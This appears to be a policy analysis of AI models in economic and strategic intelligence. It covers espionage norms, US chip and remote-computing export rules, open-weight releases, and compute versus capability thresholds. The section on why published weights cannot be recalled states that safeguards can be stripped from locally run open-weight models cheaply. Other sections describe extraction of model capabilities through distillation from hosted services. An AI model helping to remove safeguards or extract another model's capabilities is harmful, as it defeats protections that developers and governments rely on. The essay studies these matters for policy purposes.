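The main promises of 2015 concern theft. But a model can estimate the unannounced opening date of a company's new factory without anyone breaking into its network, by combining the company's job adverts, planning applications, patents and customs records with its suppliers' accounts. Patient analysts could always do this for a few important companies. A model reduces the work enough to try it for thousands, although many of the estimates will be wrong.

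The American order even encourages this method. Before intercepting communications, agencies must consider less intrusive sources, including public ones, and prefer them where they are suitable. This requirement protects privacy, but it also steers analysts towards material that the ban on helping American companies does not cover.

Inference is also harder to detect than theft. Lawfare argued that private security companies had helped to verify the 2015 understanding, because their data gave both governments evidence of compliance. The companies could collect that data because a break-in leaves traces on the victim's network. A ministry that runs a model over public records on its own computers leaves no traces on the network of the company it is studying.

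Some laws already restrict inference, but mostly inference about people. In October 2026, France's data protection authority issued guidance on when a business may work out someone's work email address from public information, as Gen Temizer Erdogan Girgin's *Two-Minute Recap Data Protection Law Matters Around The Globe* (2026) reports. Quebec's regulator has warned organisations against assuming they may freely collect and reuse publicly accessible personal information, according to Fasken (2026). Such rules might protect the profiles a factory's engineers post online, but not its production plans. EU data protection law also exempts member states' national security work.

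Trade secret law can occasionally reach further. In *E. I. du Pont v. Christopher* (1970), an American appeals court held that photographing a half-built methanol plant from an aircraft was an improper way to discover DuPont's secret process, even though the photographers had not trespassed. The court reasoned that DuPont could not reasonably be expected to put a roof over a building site. Job adverts and customs records are a weaker basis for a trade secret claim, because someone chose to release them or the law makes them public.

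Economists and market analysts make the same kinds of inference every day. A central bank economist might use a model to read customs records and job adverts for signs of a recession. An investment analyst might use the same records to estimate one factory's output and advise clients whether to buy its owner's shares. Financial regulation restricts analysts' sources rather than their inferences. Under the "mosaic theory", they may combine public facts with minor private ones, even if the conclusion would move the share price, but they generally may not trade on important inside information that someone disclosed in breach of a duty.

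A government official has sources that people outside government lack, including intercepted messages and confidential company filings. If some of this material goes into the prompt with public records, the answer may not show which sources it relied on. A report labelled "public sources only" is credible only if the agency keeps a record of everything the model received.

### Three cases

In a hypothetical case, an agency wants to estimate how many AI chips a rival's new factory can make. Shipments of machines and chemicals suggest the factory processes 20,000 to 30,000 silicon wafers a month, and adverts for night-shift technicians suggest it runs around the clock. If each wafer holds 60 chips and between 40% and 70% of them work, the factory makes between 480,000 and 1.26 million working chips a month. A model can gather the records and do the arithmetic quickly, but shipping and hiring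 data reveal little about the share of chips that work, and the factory will keep that figure secret.

If the estimate goes to a minister who is reviewing export controls, it is economic intelligence under all the texts. The American order would even let an agency intercept the secret figure if national security required it. The agency would cross the line if it gave the estimate to a domestic chipmaker deciding whether to cut its prices. Sharing it with the whole domestic industry would also cross the line, because the order bars collecting secrets to help business sectors as well as single companies. Publishing it for everyone, including the rival, would be easier to defend.

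The second case is a trade negotiator who needs to know which tariffs the other side would give up. A model can compare ministers' speeches, past agreements and industry lobbying in the other country to predict, for example, that its government will protect dairy farmers before car makers. This is also economic intelligence, because the recipient is an official and the subject is another government's intentions. The negotiator wants to help domestic exporters, but a tariff cut applies to every exporter that qualifies, while a stolen price list helps whoever holds it. Trade negotiators routinely consult companies, which increases the risk of passing them intelligence they could use against competitors. If the model has also estimated the lowest price at which a particular foreign car maker can survive, the negotiator should not share that figure with the car maker's competitors.

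In the third case, a domestic railway builder is competing with a foreign company for a contract in another country. The builder is a national champion, a company its government favours as the country's leader in an industry. An intelligence agency uses a model to analyse the foreign company's past bids, wage costs and suppliers' accounts, and the model predicts a bid of $410 million to $430 million. The agency passes this estimate to the builder, which bids $405 million.

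The existing norms were meant to prevent intelligence work with this purpose, but none of them clearly forbids it if the agency used only public data, because nobody intercepted a message, stole a secret or used an illegal method. The American order could apply if the agency checked the estimate against an intercepted email, and the 2015 understanding could also apply if the agency hacked the foreign company, even though the prediction might be exactly the same.

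Stealing a bid price may also do harm sooner than stealing a design. Austin (2026) doubts common estimates of what espionage costs, and quotes two European researchers who argue that a country with all the blueprints for a weapon would still lack much of what it needs to build one. A competitor can use a stolen bid price immediately, without any further know-how.

As a government might point out, the railway builder could buy a model and make the prediction itself, and competitors do study each other's bids. There are still good reasons to forbid the handover, even when the data are public. An agency that regularly serves companies will be tempted to improve its predictions with secret material, and outsiders could not tell if it did. It would also have to choose which domestic companies to help.

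### Controlling the user or the method

Control by method means forbidding a technique. A ban on hacking is still worth having because it protects facts that public records do not reveal, such as the proportion of the chip factory's chips that work. But it does not cover the public-data version of any of the three cases, which all involve collecting records, extracting figures and estimating an unknown. Banning that kind of analysis would stop the central bank economist and the investment analyst, and would be almost impossible to enforce against an agency running a model on an isolated network.

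Under control by end user, a developer or government could refuse the model to a foreign national champion, or to an agency known to work for one. This would stop some direct use, but a contractor could open the account instead, and anyone can run an open-weight model. Existing categories may also miss the relevant users, since the American export rule on military-intelligence users was not written for trade ministries or railway builders. A rule based on the user also can't easily separate the chip estimate from the bid prediction when the same agency makes both, so refusing that agency a model would prevent legitimate work along with the abuse.

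A government can set a more precise rule for its own agencies by controlling who receives their results. It could prohibit them from giving companies any estimate of a named competitor's prices, costs or plans, whatever the source, with an exception for warnings about threats such as sabotage. The Lowy Institute's *The smarter way to exploit China's technical expertise* notes that Australia already forbids state espionage for commercial gain, "but only just". A rule on recipients would also cover cases that involve no espionage. To enforce it, inspectors would need records of who requested and received each report. They should look closely at reports on individual foreign companies that no minister or department requested, and at officials who brief a domestic company shortly before it submits a bid.

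## Choosing what to control: chips, model weights, access or use

A government can check who received its own agencies' reports, but it cannot inspect a rival's ministry, so to limit the rival's analysis it has to control something the rival needs to produce it. AI analysis depends on a chain of suppliers and users. Companies make chips, data centres rent out computing power, and a developer trains a model and holds its weights. The developer or a cloud company may then offer access to the model through an interface. An agency uses the model to analyse its files and gives the resulting report to a reader.

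| Point of control | Who holds it | What the holder can observe | Usual evasion | Civilian activity affected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | Chip companies and exporters, then data centre owners | Type, number, buyer and destination | Smuggling, front companies, foreign subsidiaries | Commercial AI and scientific computing |
| Rented computing | Data centre and cloud companies | The customer and the capacity rented, but not usually the content | Intermediaries, hidden ownership, several small contracts | Foreign companies and universities that rent instead of buying |
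| Model weights | The developer, until publication; then anyone with a copy | Transfers before publication, nothing afterwards | Theft, copying, renaming | Open research and products built on open-weight models |
| Hosted access | The developer or a cloud company | Accounts, payments, prompts and answers | False accounts, proxies, resellers | Every customer of the service |
| Use | The agency doing the analysis | Prompts, source files and logs | Contractors, unlogged copies, a false description of the work | Little if the rule names agencies, much if it names techniques |
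| Product | The agency and its readers | Who requested and received each report | Spoken briefings, rewritten reports | Almost none |

Chips are the easiest to count, because they are physical objects and few companies make the advanced ones. They are also the furthest removed from the analysis itself, so an exporter may know which data centre bought a chip but not whether it will be used to translate intercepted calls or model the weather. Inspectors with an agency's logs would know exactly what the analysis was for, but only that agency's own government can send them.

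Hosted access is the one point where an outside company can read the work itself, and developers detect some abuse there. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* reports that Anthropic said it had observed nearly 200 million exchanges linked to suspected distillation (training one model on another's answers) and attributed them to Chinese developers including Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai. Intelligence analysis would be much harder to notice. Some current models accept a million tokens (words or pieces of words) in one prompt, so an analyst could submit a 50-million-token file in 50 prompts, and a law firm preparing for a trial might do the same.

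### What it takes to read a file and to train a model

A model performs about two operations, a multiplication and an addition, per active parameter for each token it reads. The parameters are essentially the weights, and the active ones are those the model uses for that token. Many large models use only a small share of their parameters at a time. Moonshot's Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, mostly divided among 896 "expert" networks, and activates 16 of these networks per request, according to The Indian Express' *Moonshot AI unveils Kimi K3, the world’s largest open-weight AI model*. If nearly all the parameters are in the experts, about 50 billion are active.

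Suppose an analyst has 50 million tokens of documents, equivalent to about 375 English books of 100,000 words each, and a model with 100 billion active parameters. Reading everything once takes:

2 × 10^11 operations per token × 5 × 10^7 tokens = 10^19 operations

The reading task would take about 10^19 operations. One accelerator, a chip built for AI, might sustain 3 × 10^14 operations a second, about a third of the peak speed of Nvidia's H100. At that rate, it would finish in about 33,000 seconds, or just over nine hours. A training run of 10^26 operations, which some rules use as a threshold, is ten million times larger than the reading task.

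One chip may not have enough memory, because it would have to store all of a model's parameters, including the inactive ones. At one byte each, Kimi K3's parameters would take up 2.8 terabytes, the memory of 35 H100s. Buying that many would be a substantial expense for a university department but a small one for a defence ministry. The chips would share the work, so if each were as efficient as a single chip working alone, they would complete 10^19 operations in about 16 minutes.

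This estimate leaves out the extra computation needed to relate distant passages in very long prompts, and the text that models generate while they reason. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from Z.ai, used about 43,000 output tokens per task on a standard set of tests, according to figures that Willison quotes. A thousand questions at that rate would add 43 million tokens, nearly doubling the total, and models generate tokens more slowly than they read them. A team of AI agents might also reread the file many times. But even if all this multiplied the computation by 100, the total would still be a hundred-thousandth of that used in the training run.

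Limits on computing therefore slow model training far more than the use of models for analysis. The new American rule on rented computing, for example, requires a licence for more capacity than about 750 H100s provide. At the same sustained speed, 750 H100s would take about 14 years to complete the training run but 44 seconds to read the analyst's file.

If 5,000 analysts each submitted a new file of that size every day, however, the agency would need about 1,900 chips running continuously. Public services need far more. After Moonshot launched an earlier model, Kimi K2, in July 2025, it acknowledged users' complaints that the service was slow. Mint's *China has top-flight AI models. But it is struggling to run them* argues that chip restrictions had hurt Chinese companies most when they had to serve a trained model to the public. Such a shortage may hardly affect an intelligence agency if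 the state gives it first access to chips.

Training and inference are also harder to separate than they were. Somala argued in *Ban the H20* (March 2025) that American controls concentrated on training hardware and left China able to buy chips suited to inference, such as Nvidia's H20. Developers use inference to generate training data for new models, so those chips help to make models as well as run them. Qian cites an estimate in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* that post-training, which refines a model after its first large training run, would take 55% of OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined computing by late 2026, up from about 5% in early 2024. Limiting inference chips can therefore slow a rival's work on its next model, even if it barely affects the analysts using the current one.

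### The American rule on rented computing

The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. Chinese companies responded partly by renting chips in other countries, especially in Southeast Asia. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs the controls, had advised that providing computing capacity was not an export, because the provider sent the customer no goods, software or technology. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) describes a new rule restricting remote access to these chips as a significant exception to that advice.

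The rule took effect on 19 November 2026. As National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains, a supplier needs a licence if it knows its chips are going to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that will give a restricted company access to more than 12 million units of "total processing performance". This measure multiplies a chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations a second, by the number of bits in the numbers it processes. An H100 scores about 16,000, so the threshold is about 750 H100s. A company is restricted if it or its ultimate parent is headquartered in Macau or a country under an American arms embargo. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) lists China, Russia, Iran and North Korea among 22 such countries.

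The licence requirement also applies to installed chips if their owner starts using them for a restricted customer. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that it extends to intermediaries that train or supply models for restricted companies. If a data centre refuses to identify its customers, BIS presumes that the supplier knows of a prohibited use. Shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil now need licences too, but companies headquartered in the United States are exempt if they report monthly.

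The main test is where the customer has its headquarters, not what it will use the chips for. A Chinese drug company that wants to rent 1,000 H100s to study proteins needs a supplier with a licence. A contractor that rents 100 to read foreign ministries' documents is well below the threshold, although separate rules on military and intelligence customers may still apply. BIS exempted commercial recommender systems, which online shops and social media companies use to choose what to show people. This protects a large civilian business but doesn't help the drug company.

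BIS adds up capacity within one data centre or across "linked" centres that share work. A customer could apparently rent smaller amounts from several unrelated providers and stay below the threshold at each. The customer could then split up document analysis, processing January's files under one contract and February's under another. Training a large model this way is difficult because the chips must constantly exchange results, but it may be possible. Semafor's *Chinese tech grapples with compute shortage* cites a report that Moonshot pieced together capacity from several cloud providers while developing Kimi K3.

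The threshold cannot exempt a university laboratory without also exempting a team of intelligence analysts, and the previous American framework had the same problem. The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 would have required only a notification for orders of up to about 1,700 H100s. Khaleej Times' *How the new AI chip rule from the US will work* reported that, according to the government, most orders were smaller than this, especially those from universities and medical institutions. Lowering the limit to stop the analysts would mean requiring a license for the laboratory's orders too, and the analysts could still use chips made in their own country.

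The rule may also face a legal challenge. BIS had supported a bill giving it authority over remote access, which suggests it once thought it needed a new law. The bill passed the House of Representatives, according to ETV Bharat's *Trump Administration Moves To Block China From Indirect Access* (2026), but BIS issued the rule without the new law. If a court decided that renting out computing is not an export, the government would still control the sale of chips but might lose control over how they are used after they arrive.

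Another approach restricts how an exported chip may be used. In January 2026, the United States began considering licences to export Nvidia's H200, a more capable chip than the H20, to customers in China. According to ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau*, exporters must confirm that the chips will not go to military-intelligence users or uses. They must also submit the buyer's procedures for preventing remote access by such users, and list intended remote customers connected with China and six other countries. This comes closer to controlling intelligence analysis than a limit on capacity does. But exporters cannot see the prompts that customers will run in a Chinese data centre, so they cannot observe whether the chips are used as promised.

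### How companies get round chip controls

The simplest method is to buy chips through a company that does not appear to be Chinese. In May 2026, BIS clarified that a company headquartered in China needs a licence even if the office receiving the chips is elsewhere. BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) dates this requirement to November 2023. Quartz (2026) describes suspicions that Chinese companies had nevertheless obtained Nvidia's most advanced chips through subsidiaries in countries such as Malaysia.

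Buyers can also evade export controls by using false names. Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year-in-Review and 2026 Mid-Year Update* (2026) describes how Cadence, an American maker of chip-design software, supplied a customer called Central South CAD Center. The name was an alias of China's National University of Defense Technology, which was on the US trade blacklist. Cadence pleaded guilty to exporting without licences and faced $140 million in penalties and forfeitures. The case involved design tools rather than AI chips, but it shows that a military institution can pass as a civilian customer for years.

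Smuggling also continues. Mint reported in mid-2025 that about $1 billion worth of banned chips had entered China since April. In November 2026, Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher, said his own research showed that DeepSeek, Moonshot and two other Chinese companies had developed their latest models on Nvidia's banned Blackwell chips, according to Singh in *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips*. This is one researcher's finding, but models trained on chips their developers could not legally import would be a sign that chip controls are failing. Other warning signs are a new reseller whose orders far exceed its known business, and a data centre whose operator cannot explain who uses most of its capacity.

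### Effects on Chinese developers so far

Testers usually measure the gap between Chinese and American models in months, by comparing a Chinese model's release date with that of the American model that performed about as well. In May 2026, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) found that GLM-5.2, released in June, was similar overall to GPT-5.2, released six months earlier. In cyber tests, its closest match was Claude Opus 4.6, released four months before GLM-5.2.

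In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) estimated that the leading open-weight models were four to seven months behind the frontier in cyber skills, compared with six to ten months through most of 2025. But The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* points out that CAISI's broader tests in May suggested China was falling further behind, while an independent index showed a fairly steady gap. The trend depends on which tests are used and which new model has just appeared.

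In a November report on its joint investigation with the House select committee on China, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) argued that the assumption of a safe six-month lead no longer held in areas such as cybersecurity. Its main example was a newer Z.ai model that, according to an American developer, matched Mythos Preview at building cyber exploits five months after Mythos appeared. Because five months is close to six, the committee's stronger point is that anyone can download the Z.ai model, whereas Anthropic had restricted access to Mythos.

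The gap may be smaller for intelligence analysis than in the overall figures. GLM-5.2 scored 91% on a set of graduate-level science questions, level with Claude Opus 4.8. On a test of translating software between programming languages, GLM-5.2 scored 42%, compared with 80% for Mythos Preview. Answering questions from documents is probably more like answering the science questions than translating software. But models with similar scores near the top of a test can still differ in ability, and CAISI did not test political or military assessment.

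None of these figures shows how far behind China would be without the controls. Washington also kept changing the policy, restricting the H20 in April 2025, allowing sales again in July and opening the way to H200 sales in January 2026. On 8 September 2026, the FBI, the NSA and the US cybersecurity agency accused Chinese developers of extracting capabilities from American models through "malicious" distillation, according to The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026). Moonshot denies that Kimi K3's gains came from distillation and credits changes to the model's architecture. If the accusation is right, weak control of hosted access partly offset the control of chips.

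The November rule is too new to have caused the gaps measured so far, but it could widen them. Reuters, citing unnamed sources, reported in The Business Times that Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all overseas computing. Its next flagship, Kimi K4, could then slip to about mid-2027. Moonshot is unusually exposed because it rents the computing it trains on and prefers foreign providers. It has been looking for capacity in Europe, but the rule applies there too.

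Z.ai's next flagship, GLM-5.5, was already late. One source attributed the delay partly to better defences against distillation and said the computing rule could push the release into 2027. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution said in VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026) that blocking distillation slows the post-training behind smaller updates, while limiting rented computing slows the large initial training runs behind flagship models.

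The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, estimated that remote access could supply a quarter of China's AI computing by the end of 2026 and a third a year later, according to Singh. If these forecasts are right, a complete cut-off would hurt China but leave it with most of its computing. The cut-off may not be complete, because data centres that already served restricted customers have until 17 February 2027 to obtain permission, and the US Bureau of Industry and Security will decide case by case.

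Chinese developers may also replace the chips they lose access to. Z.ai and DeepSeek are working with Huawei to build systems on its Ascend chips. Paul Triolo of DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group told VOA that 2027 would be critical in showing whether such systems can sustain long training runs. Chan expects the gap to widen at first, but thinks the switch could eventually make Chinese developers less vulnerable to foreign restrictions. A government that tightens chip controls therefore risks losing influence later in exchange for a larger lead now.

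Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat* reported that by late November 2026 the best public American model, Claude Fable 5.2, had scored 65 on Artificial Analysis's index and the best Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, had scored 47. It suggested the gap could reach nine months. For intelligence analysis, the age of a rival's model matters less than whether it is good enough for the task. A model from early 2026 can still translate port notices and arrange them in a timeline.

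### Why nobody can recall published weights

Z.ai released GLM-5.2's weights in June 2026 under the MIT licence, which lets anyone use, change and redistribute them. Moonshot launched Kimi K3 on 16 July and posted its weights on 27 July, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition* (2026). Weights are files, so every download is a complete copy that keeps working even if the developer deletes the original, changes the licence for later versions or goes out of business.

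CAISI's test shows how little a developer can do to control the use of a model once it can be downloaded. CAISI staff downloaded GLM-5.2 from Hugging Face, a website for sharing models, and ran it on servers they controlled, without using the service of its developer, Z.ai. An intelligence agency could do the same and then disconnect the servers from the internet.

Recalling a released model would require finding every copy. The House committee compares this with Congress's $5 billion programme to remove telecommunications equipment made by Huawei and ZTE. Copies of a model would be harder to find than radios on masts, because users can adapt a model, rename it and build it into another product that does not disclose its origin.

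The developer's safeguards are no more durable. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 resisted some common tricks for getting round its refusals, but warned that anyone running the model on their own machines can remove its safeguards altogether. The House committee put the cost of removing them from a newer Z.ai model at a few thousand dollars of computing. Strategic analysis may not require removing them, because safeguards normally target requests for help with weapons or cyber attacks, not questions about a foreign economy.

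Published weights become dated because they contain nothing about events after training, but an analyst can make up for much of this by supplying recent documents. Limits on the model's skill are harder to overcome. Woodward and Rogoyski (2026), in *Sovereign by necessity?*, report that in a joint British and American test, Kimi K3 completed a simulated 32-step network attack once in ten attempts, while the strongest closed models completed it six or seven times. A state that wants the higher success rate still has a reason to seek access to the closed models.

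Some American policymakers have discussed restricting Chinese open-weight models. A domestic ban would mainly affect domestic users. It might reduce security risks inside American companies, but Chinese analysts would still have access to the models. According to National Law Review, Chinese models handled about 61% of the tokens on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many models, in mid-2026. Alibaba's Qwen family was the basis for about 40% of new derivative models on Hugging Face. Woodward and Rogoyski add that open weights give countries without a leading developer some protection against losing access to American models.

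### The chokepoints that remain

*How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) argues that controls can still work after publication, but only at the right chokepoints. The most decisive moment comes before publication, when a developer can still keep the weights private and protect them from theft. A government can regulate whether its own developers release their weights, but the United States had no such power over Moonshot. The AI Diffusion Rule included a worldwide licence requirement for the weights of advanced closed models, including those trained abroad on American chips. Washington never enforced it and formally rescinded it in November 2026.

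After a model's weights are published, a government can still slow development of the next model by limiting the computing power available to train it and blocking distillation from better models. If the government controls enough of the chips, it can also limit how widely a rival runs the current model. Hugging Face could remove the files and cloud companies could refuse to host them, but this would inconvenience small companies and researchers far more than an intelligence agency that already has a copy.

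Denying a rival access to a closed model gives only a temporary advantage. If an open-weight model that is equally good at analysis appears six months later, the restriction delays the rival by about six months. That delay may be useful during a crisis or while defenders repair their networks, but it is a weak reason to restrict foreign universities permanently, because the restriction would keep hindering their work after the advantage had gone. Access rules should have an expiry date, and officials should test the best open-weight models on analytic tasks before renewing the rules.

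The choice of control depends on the aim. A government that wants to slow a rival's development of new models should concentrate on chips and rented computing, where it can exempt small orders. If it wants to keep a particular capability from a rival for a few months, it has to protect the model's weights and vet who uses the hosted model. Neither approach does much to prevent bad analysis by the government's own agencies, so it also needs rules on how they use AI and on the analysis they produce.

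## Setting the threshold: training compute or tested capability

An export rule for chips can list the chips it covers, but new models appear too quickly to be listed in advance. A rule on models therefore needs a trigger, a criterion for deciding which models it covers. Governments have mostly used compute thresholds, which cover models trained with more than a stated number of operations, and capability thresholds, which cover models that pass a stated test of what they can do. The trigger needs to cover the models the government is worried about without making universities seek permission for ordinary tools.

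### What 10^26 and 10^25 set off

In January 2025, the Commerce Department's AI Diffusion Rule added model weights to the American list of controlled exports, under control number 4E091 (Bureau of Industry and Security, *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, 2025). The entry covered only closed, or unpublished, weights (Mondaq, *BIS issues new rule expanding controls on export, reexport and transfer*). The threshold was 10^26 training operations. Above it, a company needed a licence to export the weights, send them on from one foreign country to another, or transfer them within a foreign country, and the chance of getting one depended on the destination. A developer could still train a model above the threshold and sell access to it. In May 2025, days before most of the rule's requirements were due to apply, the department announced that it would not enforce them.

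The European Union's AI Act sets a threshold ten times lower. It presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations carries "systemic risk". The provider must notify the European Commission, test the model, reduce any serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. A provider can argue that its model does not belong in the category, and the Commission can add a model trained with less compute. The Act does not stop a foreign government from using such a model, and it exempts systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes.

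The harm from setting a threshold too low depends on what the threshold triggers. If a company only has to file a notice, the mistake creates some unnecessary paperwork. If the threshold triggers an export licence requirement, the same mistake could cut a foreign laboratory off from a model it depends on.

### The case for counting operations

A developer can work out the training compute before training starts. Learning from a token takes about six operations per active parameter, compared with two for reading it, because the computer must also work out how to adjust each weight. For the first large training run, called pretraining, the total is roughly:

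training compute = 6 × active parameters × training tokens

Training a model with 100 billion active parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes 9 × 10^24 operations, just under the EU threshold of 10^25. The same model would need about 170 trillion tokens to reach 10^26.

A regulator can check a developer's reported training compute against its hardware. A cluster of 100,000 accelerators, each running at the sustained speed of 3 × 10^14 operations a second used earlier, would take about 39 days to reach 10^26 operations. A company that ran the cluster for that long but reported a tenth of that compute would have to explain how it used the chips for the other five weeks.

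*Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) explains why compute thresholds suited the years when developers improved models mainly by making pretraining larger. Regulators could track the scarce chips and energy that such runs consumed, and scaling laws roughly predicted how capable the resulting model would be. A compute rule can therefore give a government some warning before a model exists, which a capability test cannot.

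Training compute is harder to count after pretraining. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and the developer trains it on a score for each attempt, so the count has to include the compute used to generate those attempts. The rule must also specify whether the compute spent on a large model counts towards the total for a smaller model distilled from it. If that compute doesn't count, a developer could keep the large model private and release a small one that falls below the threshold but has many of the same abilities.

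### Why compute thresholds age

Jared Kaplan, chief science officer of Claude's developer, Anthropic, disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, were trained with fewer than 10^26 operations. Had the Diffusion Rule been in force, Anthropic could have exported these models' weights without a licence under 4E091.

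The cause is algorithmic progress. Better training methods and data let developers reach the same ability with fewer operations. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, put many tests on one numerical scale so that they could compare models that had never taken the same test, and estimated that efficiency improves about sixfold a year. At that rate, the compute needed after *t* years for a capability that first took 10^26 operations is:

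C(t) = 10^26 ÷ 6^t

If efficiency improves sixfold each year, a capability that needed 10^26 operations when the Diffusion Rule appeared needs 1.7 × 10^25 after one year and 2.8 × 10^24 after two. The requirement falls below 10^25 after log 10 ÷ log 6 years, or about 15 months, which was about April 2026. If efficiency only tripled each year, this would happen in early 2027, so a fixed threshold would still soon be outdated.

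Compute has also become a poor way to rank models. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that GPT-5 used less pretraining compute than its predecessor, GPT-4.5. The article attributes this partly to a shortage of chips and partly to more efficient ways of improving performance, and Epoch expected larger training runs to resume. Kaplan still calls compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research. A developer with ten times as many chips can run more experiments and train better models, even if no single model exceeds the compute threshold.

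More developers can afford large training runs. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts that between 103 and 306 models will exceed the EU threshold by the end of 2028. Epoch AI concludes that regulators must either cope with a large number of models or raise the threshold over time. Raising it would exempt more of the efficient models, though lowering it would cover more mediocre ones. Some rules could instead set the threshold relative to the largest known training run, such as at a tenth of its compute. That would keep the number of covered models manageable but still select them by training compute.

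The fall in cost over time is less serious for strategic analysis than it looks, because Chinese open-weight models are four to nine months behind the frontier and a rival could probably download an equivalent model well before the 15 months were up. The bigger problem is that a new frontier model can be below the threshold on the day it is finished, when denying it to a rival would still make a difference.

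### Pretraining loss as an alternative

On 22 November 2026, Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed that developers agree on common limits based partly on pretraining loss. This measures how badly a model predicts text before any later training, so a lower loss means a better model. The loss falls when a developer finds a more efficient way to pretrain, even if the number of training operations stays the same.

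Loss does not reflect changes made to a model after pretraining. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) gives some of Kaplan's figures. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's internal capability index. GPT-4.5 had a better loss than OpenAI's o3 but scored 137 to o3's 149, so a limit on loss could have caught the weaker model and missed the stronger one. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, adds that companies use different data and divide text into tokens differently, which makes their losses hard to compare. Loss would be useful in a confidential notice to a regulator, but it is a weak basis for restricting access.

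### Capability testing under Executive Order 14409

The United States has since turned to tested capability. Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, directs officials to create a classified process for testing models' "advanced cyber capabilities" and to set the score at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the NSA makes that determination after consulting other officials (*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, Federal Register, 2026).

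The steps that follow are voluntary. A developer can ask whether a model still in development qualifies. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners", and can work with officials to choose those partners. The 30 days end when the partners get access, which may be well before the public does. The lobbying firm BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026) reports that a rejected draft allowed up to 90 days, while some in the industry wanted 14. The order states that it does not authorise compulsory licensing, although ten days later the government used a separate export power against Anthropic.

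Outsiders still do not know where the threshold is. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that the order never defines "covered frontier model", and warns of gaps if major developers decline to take part or the criteria are too narrow. The White House said on 3 August that it had finished the framework, but *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* (Wang, 2026) reported that the administration had not disclosed the document, the testing metrics or the start date. When *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) reviewed the framework in October, it was still unclear which models were covered.

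There is a reasonable case for keeping the test questions secret, because developers who knew them could train a model to do well or badly on them, and a rival could learn which weaknesses worry the NSA. *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026) notes that the government has long published export thresholds for encryption and computer hardware while keeping its assessment methods classified. Officials could likewise say which abilities they test and what happens when a model passes, without publishing the questions. A university planning a three-year project could then judge whether it might lose the model halfway through.

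The NSA is an obvious choice to test models' cyber skills because it has the expertise and the secret information. *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported in August on the agency's key role in the testing programme. The agency also has an interest in the outcome, since access for testing could give its own intelligence work a head start. The order calls for limits on how the government uses the models it receives, but outsiders have not seen those limits and so cannot check them.

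CAISI, a civilian body in the Commerce Department, also tests models before release. It had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, according to *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies* (Edwards, 2026). Developers often give CAISI versions with the safeguards reduced or removed, which is the right way to measure capability because a model that refuses a task can look unable to do it.

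### What a test of strategic analysis would measure

Executive Order 14409 would not cover a model that was excellent at interpreting a rival's defence budget but poor at hacking. Testing directly for that analytical ability is difficult because existing tests depend on an observable result. In a cyber test, the model either takes over the simulated network or fails. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025) describes a biology test in which novices simulate the main steps of an attack with and without a model, and evaluators compare how often they succeed.

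The comparison suggested earlier between analysts with and without a model would often have no correct answer to score against. The rival's leaders may not have decided yet whether to blockade the island. If no blockade happens, an analyst who predicted one may have been wrong, or the warning may have led the minister to send ships that deterred it.

Testing the skills separately is more practical. Testers could hide 200 known facts in a 50-million-token file and count how many the model finds. They could plant a forged report and see whether the model's conclusion changes. They could grade forecasts with the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 80% scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it doesn't, while always answering 50% scores 0.25.

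Suitable test cases are also hard to find. Past crises have known outcomes, but the model's training data probably includes them. A fictional crisis avoids this problem, but its correct answer depends on what its designer believes about how states behave. Events after the model's training are the fairest test cases, though few of them resemble a blockade and some take years to resolve.

Even a well-designed test would not identify a model specially suited to intelligence work, because lawyers, insurers and historians need the same skills the test would measure. Restricting strategic analysis would therefore affect almost everyone who uses a model for research, whereas restricting the ability to break into a hardened network affects relatively few legitimate users, since few people outside computer security need it.

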